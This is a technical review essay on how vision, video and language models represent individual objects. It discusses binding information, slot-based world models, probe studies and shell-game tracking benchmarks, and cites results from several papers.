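Marking two patches as part of one object is different from encoding which attributes belong together. Suppose every image shows either a red square and a blue circle, or a blue square and a red circle. Every image contains red, blue, a square and a circle, so a network that encodes only a list of attributes can't distinguish the two kinds of scene.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure the missing information in bits. Let F record which attributes are present, O record which objects are present, and Z be the network's activations. The information about objects beyond what the attributes explain is

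I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the two scenes above are equally likely, a network that binds colour to shape has 1 bit of this information, and one that only lists attributes has none.

Probe-based estimates for several vision transformers put less than half of the binding information in the summary token, a single vector that stands for the whole image, and almost all of it in the full set of patch activations. If this carries over to video, a world model that predicts patch activations would start with much more information about individual objects than one that predicts a single summary vector.

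Huang and colleagues also describe failures in models that combine vision and language. In one earlier experiment, such a model described objects less accurately as more of them shared attributes. The visual part of a model may therefore contain binding information that the rest doesn't use well. Huang and colleagues' definition treats objects as distinct combinations of attributes, so two identical red squares count as different objects only if location is one of the attributes.

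### The effect of predicting the next state

Saanum, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2024), in *Next State Prediction Gives Rise to Entangled, Yet Compositional Representations of Objects*, tested the argument from prediction directly. They trained small world models without labels and without slots. An encoder compresses each frame into one vector, z, and a second network, d, predicts the next vector from the current one and, in some datasets, an action a. The main model minimises

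‖z_next − d(z, a)‖² + max(0, λ − ‖z_other − d(z, a)‖²)

The first term pulls the prediction towards the vector for the real next frame. The second pushes the prediction away from the vectors for other frames until the squared distance reaches λ. This contrast stops the encoder from giving every frame the same vector, which would make prediction easy but useless.

They used five datasets:

- coloured cubes on a grid
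- a simulation of three interacting bodies
- four flat shapes that move, turn and change size
- 3D videos that always contain the same five cubes
- 3D videos in which the number of objects, their shapes and their physical properties vary

The test of whether a model separated the objects used pairs of frames in which only one object had changed. A linear classifier predicted which object it was from the absolute difference between the two frames' vectors. With the largest training sets, accuracy was close to 100% on the grid cubes and the three bodies, and around 70% on the harder datasets. For networks with random weights, it was only slightly above chance.

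A comparison model trained on frames from the same datasets learned to match each frame with an altered copy of itself, without predicting anything. It also scored close to chance, which is the best evidence here that prediction itself matters. The pattern was similar but weaker in models that reconstructed pixels, where those that predicted the next frame generally separated objects better than those that reconstructed the current one. Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to object separation, since the model that reconstructed the current frame produced better 3D images but separated the objects less well.

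The representations of different objects overlapped in the vector z. For example, suppose that moving the red cube changes two entries of z by 1 and 4, while moving the blue cube changes them by 4 and 1. Both entries respond to both cubes, but a linear classifier can still identify which cube moved by checking which entry changed more. Saanum and colleagues think this overlap may be useful. In their models, the same action tended to change z in similar ways whichever object it affected, so learning from pushing one cube might help a model predict how another will move. Their model also predicted the future as well as a similar model with slots, and sometimes better.

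However, the grid cubes differ in colour, and the four flat shapes differ in both shape and colour, so the classifier could identify the object that moved by colour alone. The results show that prediction encourages a network to represent the objects in a scene separately, but only a test with identical objects could show that it represents them as individuals.

### Finding objects with simulated pushes

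Saanum and colleagues left open whether their results would extend to natural video. A Stanford group has since studied objects in much larger video models by simulating a push and observing what moves. Their paper, *Discovering and using Spelke segments* (Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues, 2025), follows the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke in defining an object as a group of physical things that reliably move together when forces act on them. This definition doesn't depend on category, so it applies equally to a car and a piece of scrap metal that nobody could name.

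An early version appeared in *Unifying (Machine) Vision via Counterfactual World Modeling* (2023). The researchers moved one patch of an image, had a video predictor fill in the rest of the next frame, and took the region that moved with the patch to be the object. But the predictor produced only one prediction for each moved patch. When someone's hand moves, their body may or may not move with it, and a single prediction that averages the two possibilities is blurry.

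Venkatesh, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model*, use a model that can generate several possible futures. The model, PSI, has 7 billion parameters and learned from about 3 million video clips. It predicts patches of colour and of optical flow, which is the direction and distance that each part of the image moves. To find an object, the researchers give PSI a photograph, specify that the camera is still, and set a motion v for one patch. PSI then generates the motion f(p) at every other point p. They repeat this with eight pushes and compute

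score(p) = average of v · f(p)

Points with a high enough score belong to the object. Suppose there are two identical mugs on a table and the researchers push one of them 10 pixels to the right. If PSI moves that whole mug 9 pixels to the right and the table stays still, the mug's points score 90 and the table's score 0. The other mug may also happen to move 5 pixels to the right, which scores 50. But if it moves 5 pixels down when the next push is 10 pixels up, it scores −50, so its average falls to 0 while the pushed mug's average stays high.

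The camera has to stay still, or the model could treat a push as camera movement and shift the whole scene. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes another way to keep the camera still, by holding the corners of the image fixed.

On SpelkeBench, a set of photographs with outlines of movable objects, PSI's regions overlapped the true ones by 68.1% on average. SAM2, a segmentation model that learns from human annotations, reached 62.3%. CutLER and ProMerge, which use features from DINO encoders, reached 42.3% and 43.1%, and tended to merge objects of the same category. DINOv2's later layers also merge identical cars. These results suggest that a model can separate objects better when it has learned to predict their motion.

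These scores come from a test that gave each method a point on the object. When the methods had to find all the movable objects themselves, PSI's advantage over ProMerge was small and statistically unclear (0.38 against 0.36 on a measure that accounts for both missed objects and false detections). PSI also wasn't trained only to predict raw video, because its training included optical flow that a separate network had estimated from the videos. A version without flow reached 57.6% on the first test, so flow helped a lot but wasn't essential.

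PSI may still use categories, even though the definition of an object doesn't. It could recognise a mug and move all of it because mugs in its training videos moved that way. Testing it on unfamiliar shapes would help to rule this out. Separate objects can also move together. When Venkatesh and colleagues pushed the object at the bottom of a stack, the predicted motion included the things it supported. PSI also learned from pairs of frames at most a second apart, so the pushes show how it groups a scene at one moment but provide little evidence about whether it can follow an object over time.

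### Binding IDs in language models

Language models face a similar problem when they read "Alice lives in Shanghai and Bob lives in Paris" and have to match each person with the right city. Category labels can't determine the match because they are the same for both pairs. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt studied this in *How do language models bind entities in context?* (2023). According to Li, Salehi and colleagues, they found that the model links a person to an attribute by adding a code, called a binding ID, to the activations. Researchers can edit these codes so that the model matches Alice with Paris and Bob with Shanghai.

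Li, Salehi and colleagues based their split into f and b partly on this work. They also point to findings that the codes still work when researchers combine them linearly, and that codes close together are hard to distinguish. A binding ID therefore seems to be more like a position along a few directions than a separate label for each person. Qin Dai and colleagues later studied these codes in language models too.

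*Objects as Addresses* cites two 2026 papers, one by Rim Assouel and colleagues and one by Raphi Kang and colleagues, that describe something similar in models that combine vision and language. According to these papers, the models use spatial IDs to retrieve particular objects and reason about their locations. This supports the idea that ordinary training leads to codes for individual objects in more than one kind of network. But a code based on location is less useful in video than in a still image, because the network has to update it whenever the object moves.

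### How far the separation goes

The best-supported claim is that networks can tell apart individuals of the same category. In *Objects as Addresses*, attention did this better than chance in all eight encoders, even with distance and direction matched. However, the supervised model reached an AUC of only 0.65, and location was still available as a cue.

There is less evidence that the same readout works for new categories. The heads that *Objects as Addresses* selected on about 100 Pascal VOC images also separated individuals in COCO, and the ranking of heads was nearly the same in both datasets (correlations of 0.93 to 0.98). But COCO includes the categories in Pascal VOC, so this isn't a strict test of new categories. Tartaglini and Lepori used random blobs, which belong to no familiar category. They found attention heads, mostly in the first four layers, that respond when an outline continues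 smoothly from one patch to the next. Heads that did this for blobs tended to do it for open curves and natural objects too, with an average correlation of 0.66. Disabling the top five often hurt the same-object probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. Networks evidently learn some grouping cues that don't depend on category, but following an outline is only one step towards representing an individual.

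It is less clear whether individual and category occupy separate subspaces. In the attention heads that *Objects as Addresses* selected, queries and keys were best at distinguishing individuals, while values, which carry the information the head passes on, were best at distinguishing categories. Each head partly separates the two, but it computes queries, keys and values from the same activation, where the directions for individual and category may overlap. Saanum and colleagues found overlapping codes even for different objects. Full separation seems unnecessary for good prediction, so there may be little reason for training to produce it.

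Editing a model's representation of an individual without changing its representation of the category works best in language models, where researchers can swap the city that goes with each person. In vision, shuffling the binding part of DINOv2's representations reduced the overlap score for individuals by about 20% and the score for categories by about 11%, so the edit was only partly selective. Simulated pushes can move one mug and leave an identical one in place, but they change the model's input, so they don't show which activations represent the mug. A more direct test would be to swap the internal marks that a video model uses to distinguish two identical cars.

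## The case that the signal is mostly nearness, appearance and category

Much of this evidence has a simpler explanation, in which the network doesn't represent individuals. Two patches of the same car are usually close together, often share a colour and texture, and always show the same kind of thing, so a probe could classify most pairs correctly from these similarities alone. On this view, the probe should do worse as the patches get further apart, and it should often classify patches from two different cars as belonging to the same car.

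Singal, an independent researcher, tested both predictions on DINOv2-Large and its successor, DINOv3-Large, in a preprint. Li, Salehi and colleagues had found same-object information in image encoders, and Singal used the same method to investigate what that information consists of.

### The effect of distance

Singal took pairs of patches from the same object and measured how the probe's probability of "same" changed with the distance d between them, counted in patches. The results fitted the curve

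P(same | d) = a·exp(−d/λ) + c

The first term shrinks with distance, falling to about 37% of its value with every λ patches. The constant c is the floor that remains however far apart the patches are. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart, which gave λ ≈ 5.5 and c ≈ 0.43. The preprint doesn't state a, but if 0.69 applies to patches about 2 apart, a is about 0.37. For two patches 10 apart, the formula then gives

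P = 0.37 × exp(−10/5.5) + 0.43 ≈ 0.06 + 0.43 = 0.49

So the probe's output would be close to even for two patches of the same bus that were 10 patches apart. CLIP gave a similar curve, with λ ≈ 7.6 and c ≈ 0.42.

Accuracy on same-object pairs also fell as objects got larger, from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 or more. This seems to be mainly because large objects contain more distant pairs. In ADE20K, pairs 6 to 10 patches apart had an average probability of 0.60 to 0.62 whatever the object's size.

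The preprint's "linear" probe, one of three types it uses, multiplies two activations entry by entry and takes a weighted sum of the products. It therefore corresponds to what Li, Salehi and colleagues call a diagonal quadratic probe, not to their linear probe, which adds the activations.

Singal regards the fall as close to expected, because neighbouring patches tend to have similar activations, and puts more weight on the floor, which nearness can't explain. But the floor is hard to interpret without the probability for two *different* objects equally far apart, which the preprint doesn't give. A floor of 0.43 would mean that the probe still had a lot of information about distant patches if that probability were 0.10, but almost none if it were 0.40. λ is also uncertain, because it changes with the type of probe and how Singal groups the distances.

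The signal's fall with distance is also compatible with some ways of representing individuals. The attention heads that Tartaglini and Lepori describe follow an outline from one patch to the next, so they would probably link nearby patches more reliably than distant ones. The fall is therefore evidence against a mark that is equally clear on every patch of an object, but a network could still have a mark that gets weaker or noisier across a large object.

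Two of Singal's other results fit either view. First, the probe grouped a part, such as a handle, with its mug as often as it grouped two patches of the mug. The probe is therefore unlikely to be comparing only narrow categories like "handle" and "mug", but it may have learned this grouping from its labels, since the outline of a mug normally includes its handle. Second, hiding part of an object made little difference after matching for size (0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 points in DINOv2). Part of each object remained visible, so this result provides no evidence about objects that disappear completely.

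### The same-class gap

The second prediction also held. The probe was worse at recognising that two patches came from different objects when the objects belonged to the same class. This same-class gap was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, and it stayed at about 13 points after matching for distance or size. On COCO it was 10.5 points, rising to 27.8 for objects smaller than 24 patches. The figure for each DINO model comes from the layer with the largest gap out of four. At the other layers, the gap was between 4.0 and 6.8 points.

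Singal concludes that the part of the signal that doesn't fade with distance groups patches by class rather than by individual. The gap does show that category affects the probe's answers, but it can't show that information about individuals is absent. Three imaginary probes illustrate why:

| Imaginary probe | Correct on two objects of different classes | Correct on two objects of the same class | Gap |
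|---|---|---|---|
| Separates individuals well | 95% | 82% | 13 points |
| Barely separates them | 63% | 50% | 13 points |
| Compares perfectly recognised categories only | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The first two have the same gap but very different abilities. A probe that relied only on category, and always recognised it, would have a 100-point gap. Real probes make mistakes about category, which would shrink the gap, but a 13-point gap is still weak evidence that the signal is only category.

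The same problem affects Singal's comparison with plain feature similarity. A classifier that only set a threshold on the similarity of two activations had a gap of 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3, about half the trained probe's. Singal infers that the probe's class bias goes beyond the overlap between features. But a poor classifier can have a small gap because it does badly on both kinds of pairs. If plain similarity classified 70% of different-class pairs and 65% of same-class pairs correctly, its gap would be 5 points, yet it would be worse at separating individuals than the first probe in the table.

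The gap can even be misleading, because a layer with a small gap may still be poor at keeping individuals apart. Singal found the smallest gap in DINOv2-Large at the last layer, but Li, Salehi and colleagues found that the last layers of the same model merge identical cars. Although the two studies used different images and probes, the conflict is a good reason to look for the absolute rate at which a network tells same-class objects apart.

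Singal's preprint reports only the gap, but *Objects as Addresses* gives absolute scores for its matched same-class test. Across eight encoders, the similarity of full activations reached an AUC of 0.55 to 0.63, not far above chance. This supports the sceptical view of ordinary feature similarity, since little signal remains once category and nearness are controlled for.

The best comparison of queries or keys inside selected attention heads, however, reached 0.62 to 0.81, depending on the encoder. Category and nearness can't explain the higher scores. The difference also appeared when the researchers clustered patches without labels. Clusters based on part of a selected head's query matched the true individuals with a score of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clusters based on the final layer's activations scored 0.289 and tended to merge objects of one category. *Objects as Addresses*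 didn't train a pairwise probe, so it doesn't show how well one would do on the same matched pairs.

### Location as a code for individuals

The sceptical view can be revised to say that these heads separate locations, not individuals. *Objects as Addresses* describes how they might do this. In the DINOv2 head it studied most closely, the researchers averaged the keys at each position over many images. A quadratic function of row r and column c accounted for 91% of the variation in the average key across positions, compared with 67% for a linear function. A query can use this pattern to favour one part of the image, with a score of the form

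F(r, c) = αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc

The first two terms shift attention towards one side of the image, and the others let it peak around a region in the middle, such as one zebra. Each patch's query sets the five coefficients. In the original DINO model, these coefficients distinguished individuals with an AUC of 0.644, slightly better than the full comparison in the same head (0.623). Most of what this head encodes about individuals may therefore be which part of the image a patch should attend to.

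But encoding a shared location requires more than detecting that two patches are close. If three patches lie in a row, with the first two on one zebra and the third on the next, the middle patch is equally close to both neighbours and may look equally like both. To assign it the same location as the first patch, the network has to detect roughly where one zebra ends and the other begins. Also, identical objects in a still image differ only in location, so any network would have to use location to separate them.

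This seems a good reply for still images. Sceptics can still make the narrower claim that a network may separate the individuals in one frame by location but lose track of which is which when they move.

### Appearance in video

A model could link objects across frames by appearance, because most things look much the same from one frame to the next. Earlier work suggested that transformers use appearance within a single image. According to Li, Salehi and colleagues, Paria Mehrani and John Tsotsos found in 2023 that attention tends to group patches by low-level similarity. Li, Salehi and colleagues found only modest correlations, of 0.16 and 0.20, between attention in DINOv2's middle layers and their probe's same-object scores, although they note that attention has many other functions.

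In *Video, How Do Your Tokens Merge?*, Pollard and Wray (2025) tried to make video transformers faster by repeatedly merging the patches with the most similar attention keys, including patches from different frames. In one kitchen clip, the patches of a plate merged into a single group over the first four frames, despite rapid motion blur. When the plate came back into view in the last three frames, its patches formed two new groups. In another clip, a blue towel stayed in several pieces, apparently because its underside was darker.

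They also inserted frames from a second video that showed the same kind of object and that the model classified similarly. The plates merged within each video but not across the two, and Pollard and Wray concluded that merging is almost entirely visual. This result is evidence against category as the main cue, but it doesn't show whether appearance or individual identity kept the plates apart, since they were different objects that also looked different. The plate that returned is more informative because it was a single object and still ended up in different groups. But these are a few illustrations, and a merging rule based on similar keys may miss information encoded in the model in another form.

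### Shell games with identical objects

A stricter test uses objects that look the same and change places. In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) introduced VET-Bench, a test for models that answer questions about videos. In 50 synthetic videos, a ball goes under one of three identical cups. In 50 others, three cards, one of them a queen, turn face down. The objects then swap places five times, at two seconds per swap, and the model has to choose the final position of the ball or queen. Guessing would be right a third of the time. No single frame shows the answer, but the objects move gradually enough for a viewer to follow each one without ambiguity.

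Every existing model that Liu and Lee tested, including Gemini-3-Pro, scored near chance. Most were almost perfect with no swaps, but their accuracy dropped substantially after a single swap. Even with only two objects, models didn't clearly beat the 50% expected from guessing.

Real videos had partly hidden this weakness. The Perception Test, an older benchmark, includes videos of cup games, some with cups that are transparent or look different from the others. Gemini-3-Pro scored 80% on the full set of cup games, but 36% on the 107 questions left after Liu and Lee removed the videos with such cues. It scored 31% on the 65 videos with exactly three cups and at least one swap. Another comparison suggests that models have more trouble seeing the swaps than working out their effects. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 56% on a different benchmark where arrows mark each swap, but stayed near chance on VET-Bench.

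Some newer models do much better. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of models on VET-Bench and the 107 filtered questions about real cup games.

| Model | Synthetic cups | Synthetic cards | Real cup games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 34.0% | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 28.0% | 28.0% | 33.6% |
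| Qwen3-VL-235B | 22.0% | 38.0% | 38.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 30.0% | 40.0% | 33.6% |
| Molmo2, fine-tuned to write out paths | 92.0% | 90.0% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.0% | 96.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-6.1 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with a separate tracker | 100% | 100% | 51.4% |

Open models from eight families scored between 22% and 40% on the synthetic games when they answered directly. With only 50 videos per task, guessing would usually score between about 20% and 46%, so these scores are not evidence of tracking. But GPT-6.1 solved all the synthetic games. It also scored 91.3% on mirror images of the real cup games, so it probably had not memorised the answers.

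Question-answering models therefore no longer all fail at shell games. But GPT-6.1's success doesn't show that its activations encode each cup as an individual. Yang and colleagues ran both GPT models with reasoning switched on, so the models may have tracked the ball in writing ("now it's in the middle"). Both models are closed, so outside researchers can't examine their activations.

The fine-tuned version of Molmo2 shows that a model can also fail this test despite having a relevant ability. The original model could give an object's coordinates every half second when asked to track it, but when asked where the queen ended up, it answered directly and did no better than chance. Liu and Lee trained it on 300 text examples, without any video, to use a written path to answer the question, and its accuracy rose to 91%. Because the training included no video, the model could almost certainly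 track objects beforehand but had not used this ability to answer. As with the 10-month-old infants, poor performance on one task was weak evidence that the representation was missing. The fine-tuned model was still at chance on real cup games, however, so the ability was limited.

Yang and colleagues separated identifying the right cup from following it. A tracking program numbered each cup and followed it through the video. Qwen3-VL-8B only had to say which numbered cup the ball was under just after it disappeared, and the tracker supplied that cup's final position. This method solved every synthetic game. When the researchers kept the same tracks but asked the model where the ball was at the end, it scored 28% on cups and 36% on cards. The model could identify the right cup while the evidence was visible but couldn't follow it through the swaps, roughly as the narrower sceptical claim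 predicts.

Liu and Lee offer a theoretical reason why following identical objects is hard. The effect of each swap depends on the swaps before it, so a model has to combine them in order. They prove that, for five or more identical objects and videos of any length, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do this in a single pass, assuming a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. A model can avoid this limit by writing out intermediate positions, which adds steps. If the objects look different, it can search the last frame for the target. But the proof doesn't cover games with three cups and five swaps, so it can't explain the scores on VET-Bench. It also may not apply to a recurrent world model, which updates its state with every observation.

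All of these systems were trained to answer questions about video rather than to simulate it, so some of their failures may come from the step that turns their representation of the video into an answer. A world model could be given the same test by having it predict the frame in which someone lifts the cups. If it put the ball under the wrong cup, the predicted pixels would be wrong, so training on enough shell games would directly penalize losing track of the ball. Training on ordinary video probably penalizes that mistake much less often, and Yang and colleagues cite work by Xie and Alanwar in which video world models kept visible objects but lost hidden ones.

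## The case that separate object records have to be built in

If training on ordinary video rarely penalises a world model for confusing two identical objects, engineers can build a separate record for each object into the architecture. Suppose one red car is braking on the left while another speeds up on the right. If each car has its own record, "left" and "braking" are stored together, which shows that they describe the same car. The model can also update one car's record without changing the other's.

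The slot-free models of Saanum and colleagues predicted the future as well as a similar model with slots, so the claim that good prediction requires separate object records looks too strong. A more plausible claim is that a network follows individuals more reliably if it has a separate vector for each one.

### How Slot Attention works

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that most slot models still use. They compare slots to object files, because every slot uses the same format and can hold any object. The method takes the activations x of an image's patches and draws a starting vector s for each slot at random from one learned distribution. It then repeats three steps, three times in their experiments:

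1. It gives each patch i a score with each slot j, M_ij = k(x_i)·q(s_j)/√D, where k and q are learned linear maps into a space with D dimensions.
2. It turns each patch's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the slots, A_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il). This is a softmax over slots.
3. It averages the patches' contents for each slot, weighted by that slot's shares. A small recurrent network then combines this average with the slot's previous vector.

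For example, if a patch of the braking car scores 3 with slot A and 1 with slot B, slot A gets 88% of the patch and slot B gets 12%. After the update, slot A is more like the braking car, so it usually gets an even larger share in the next round. Researchers say the slots "compete" for patches because a larger share for one slot leaves less for the others. Attention more commonly normalises scores over patches, which would allow every slot to represent the same car and none to represent the road.

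Training needs no object labels. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask that specifies where the picture should appear. The model uses the masks to blend the pictures into one image, and training minimises the difference between this image and the original. Because each slot has to produce its part of the image alone, the model can reconstruct the image better when it puts things that belong together in the same slot.

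On three synthetic datasets, the resulting groups matched the true objects with scores of 91.3 to 99.5, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect (the top score excludes one outlying run). When Locatello and colleagues replaced Slot Attention with an ordinary network that produced the same number of vectors, the scores fell to between 25.1 and 60.4. This is good evidence that reserving vectors isn't enough and the competition for patches also matters.

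Slots are interchangeable because they share all their learned weights and their starting vectors are drawn from the same distribution. Locatello and colleagues prove that shuffling the starting vectors shuffles the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. An object's slot number therefore carries no information about its category. But the vector inside the slot may still encode a category such as "car", and the network may still use category to decide which patches to group.

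Interchangeability also makes identical objects harder to separate. If two slots hold the same vector, they get the same share of every patch and stay identical. The random starting vectors are meant to prevent this, but *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (2023) points out that slots can become similar during the updates and are then hard to separate. The patches of two identical cars differ mainly in their position signals, so little else may distinguish their slots.

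Slots also don't always correspond to whole objects. The survey *On permutation-invariant neural networks* (2024) describes cases in which one object occupies several slots, sometimes with each slot holding an average of the object's properties. *When Slots Compete* (2026) tries to fix this by merging slots during training. Putting two objects in one slot is worse for tracking individuals because the model no longer has a separate record for each.

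### Following a slot from frame to frame

The original Slot Attention processes a single image. A world model also has to connect the slot that holds a car now with the slot that held it a moment ago, and two recent models do this in different ways.

*Dyn-O* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts 2D video games. The model first extracts slots from each frame. It keeps a hidden state for each slot that summarises the slot's past, and updates this state using the other slots and the player's action. From the updated state, it predicts the slot's next vector. Training compares the prediction for slot 7, for example, with the contents of slot 7 in the next frame, which assumes that the slot still holds the same object.

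This assumption depends on good slots, which Dyn-O gets with outside help. During training, masks from the segmentation model SAM2 restrict each slot to one object. Wang and colleagues phase the masks out so that the finished model can run without them. In a game with many fish, the slots matched the true objects with a score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. A version trained without masks scored 0.54 and often split one fish over several slots. Averaged over four games, the scores were 0.51 with masks and 0.33 without. Having a slot for each object therefore wasn't enough for the model to find the objects reliably.

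The slots did improve prediction. Over 20 steps in unseen game levels, Dyn-O's frames had a perceptual error of 0.33, compared with 0.41 for a version that used 196 patches instead of 31 or more object slots. In the fish game, Dyn-O's predictions for each fish stayed consistent until the 15th step, while the other models lost several small fish before the 10th.

Dyn-O also tries to separate an object's lasting properties from its changing state. One network extracts static features from a slot, and training rewards it for giving the same slot similar features at different times and different slots different ones. Another network extracts dynamic features, which have to supply whatever else is needed to rebuild the slot. An adversary tries to tell whether a set of static features and a set of dynamic features come from the same slot, and the second network learns to make this difficult. Wang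 and colleagues then sorted each property into 10 bins and trained linear probes to predict the bin:

| Input to the probe | Colour (three channels) | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole slot | 82–89% | 91.8% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Static features | 67–82% | 34.9% | 37.7% | 75.3% |
| Dynamic features | 46–48% | 78.1% | 75.2% | 83.3% |
| Random features | 23–27% | 29.3% | 28.3% | 73.3% |

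The static features contain little information about position, but the dynamic features still contain quite a lot about colour, so the two are only partly separated. Wang and colleagues also swapped the static features of the player's character between two scenes and generated 30 more steps. The character changed colour, and the rest of the scene stayed almost the same. This resembles the edit that turns one kind of car into another while keeping its path.

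Neither test shows that Dyn-O distinguishes two fish of the same kind. Static features should be the same for identical fish, but training also pushes the features of different slots apart, so they might differ between individuals. The probes covered only colour, position and area. A useful test would be to let two identical fish cross and then check which slot each one is in.

*Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Nishimoto and Matsubara, 2026) describes STICA, which learns to act in simulated environments by training on futures that its world model predicts. Its slots come out in a random order in every frame, so during training the model pairs predicted slots with extracted ones in the way that makes the total difference smallest. This works well if a red car and a blue bus swap slot numbers. But if two identical cars may have crossed, a prediction that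 mixes them up can still be paired with the right answer and go unpenalized, just as it could if the error were measured in pixels.

The rest of STICA has no built-in link between a slot and its own past either. Its transformer receives the slots from past frames with a signal for time but none for slot number, so it can connect a slot to its own past only through the slot's contents.

STICA learns one fixed vector for the static background, but doesn't divide each object into lasting and changing parts. Nishimoto and Matsubara tested the design mainly by the rewards it earned. Its reward on each of eight tasks, divided by a standard baseline's, averaged 5.49, against 4.06 for DreamerV3, a leading world model without slots. But when they removed components on two of the tasks, the object-centric world model alone was only marginally better than a similar model without slots. Much of the gain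 came from how the parts that choose actions used the slots. These rewards are weak evidence about whether the model tracks individual objects, since an agent can reach a green target without keeping track of which yellow button is which.

### Slots that lose their objects

Reserving a slot for a car doesn't ensure that the car's record survives while a bus hides it. Slot Attention scales each slot's shares so that they add up to 1 across the patches. If a hidden car's slot gets only 1% of each of 100 patches, the average of those patches still enters the slot at full strength, and the record of the car gradually turns into a record of the bus. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TSA*, identify this as a cause of identity switches. They add a learned score, α, that controls how much a slot changes:

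new slot = α × (updated slot) + (1 − α) × (previous slot)

When α is near 0, the slot keeps its old contents. The same score removes the slot from the decoder, because otherwise the model could still learn to use the hidden car's slot to help draw the bus.

In *iSEE*, Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2026) added to SlotContrast, an existing slot model, a rule that freezes a slot when its attention drops well below its earlier peak. They tested it on rendered scenes where cones cover an object and sometimes carry it away. SlotContrast alone returned the object to its original slot after 32% of disappearances. Adding the rule, which has no trained parameters, raised this to 78%. SlotContrast had evidently encoded enough information to recognise most of the objects, and then overwritten it.

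They also gave each slot separate parts for appearance and position, so the model can hold a hidden object's appearance fixed while its position changes. At first this lowered the figure to 71%, because the image encoder's activations mix position into appearance. When they computed the activations without a position signal, the figure rose to 82%. Adding a component that estimates the hidden object's path, trained only on where objects reappear, raised it to 86%.

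The result was weaker on real driving videos. After a car passed behind another road user, iSEE returned it to its slot 48.4% of the time, compared with 29.0% for SlotContrast and 87.1% for a tracker trained with boxes and identities. Paudel and colleagues also report that a slot can switch to a similar-looking object. If two cars are identical, the stored appearance matches both, so only the estimated position can identify the right one.

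### Shape inside a slot

A model can keep a separate record for each object without describing the object in terms people would use. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, studied this with pentominoes, the 12 shapes made by joining five equal squares. They used a simplified model with a single slot, because with several slots the model tended to split the shape between them.

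The model could redraw shapes it had never seen. Its error on new shapes was 2.47 when training left out one shape, 2.63 when it left out three, and 6.37 when it left out half of the shapes. But a linear classifier couldn't predict the shape's name from the slot. Nonlinear classifiers could do so for familiar images but didn't generalize to new ones. When training left out half of the rotations of four shapes, their accuracy was 97.7% on familiar combinations of shape and rotation and 49.9% on new ones.

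So the model could draw new shapes, but the readout of shape didn't generalize even to new rotations of known shapes. The slot probably encoded where the edges and corners were, which is enough to draw a shape, but had no common code for "T-shape" in every orientation. This is a problem for object-centric concept bottlenecks, which explain a model through named concepts read from each slot.

The finding comes from one small model trained on still images, with one run per test, and it concerns a kind of category rather than individuals. Linear probes on Dyn-O's slots show that other properties, in this case colour and position, can be easier to read. A model trained on video might also learn a more general code for shape, because video can show the same object turning.

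### A feature grid against one record per block

*Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) compares a learned world model that has no object records with a tracker that keeps one record per object. In a simulated room, six blocks slide across the floor and bounce off the walls while an agent moves around with a camera that shows only part of the room. Each system receives 70 steps of observations, then predicts the next 70 steps from the agent's actions alone. A prediction counts as correct only if it gives the exact floor cell, so guessing succeeds less than 0.1% of the time.

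The learned model, FloWM, stores the room as a grid of 33 by 33 cells with 256 numbers in each. It keeps five copies of the grid, one for stationary blocks and one for each of four directions of motion. At every step it shifts each moving copy by one cell, which carries a block along even when the camera can't see it. A small learned layer mixes the copies so a block can change direction at a wall.

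The tracker stores estimates of each block's position and velocity as numbers, along with how uncertain each estimate is. It updates these estimates with a Kalman filter, a standard method that moves each one forward at the block's current velocity and then corrects it towards the next measurement. It also rounds each velocity to one of a few allowed speeds.

However, the tracker had far more help than FloWM, which worked from camera images. The simulator gave the tracker the outline of every visible block, its position with about one pixel of noise, and the location of the walls. It also supplied each block's true identity when McMillen and Yilmaz read out the answers. A real system would have to work out these "oracle inputs" for itself. The tracker contains no trained network, so its score measures how well one record per block can work if something else has already found the blocks.

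| Memory | In view | Out of view | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FloWM, large probe | 96.5% | 88.6% | 5.6 MB |
| FloWM, single-cell probe | 95.7% | 66.1% | 5.6 MB |
| Tracker with oracle inputs | 90.9% | 90.8% | 14 KB |

"In view" means the camera would be pointing at the block, although neither memory receives any frames at this stage. FloWM draws its own predicted frames and writes them back into the grid, which probably explains its higher scores for those blocks. The blocks out of view are a fairer test of memory.

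FloWM's score on those blocks depends heavily on the probe. The single-cell probe has 1,282 parameters for each colour of block and reads each cell separately, so it finds a block only if the grid stores it in the right cell. The large probe has 7.06 million parameters per colour, more than half as many as FloWM itself, and can combine information from the whole grid. About a quarter of the large probe's correct answers need neighbouring cells or a nonlinear calculation, so the probe may be computing part of the answer itself. By the standard that a readout should be simple, the single-cell probe's 66% is the better estimate of what the grid encodes directly.

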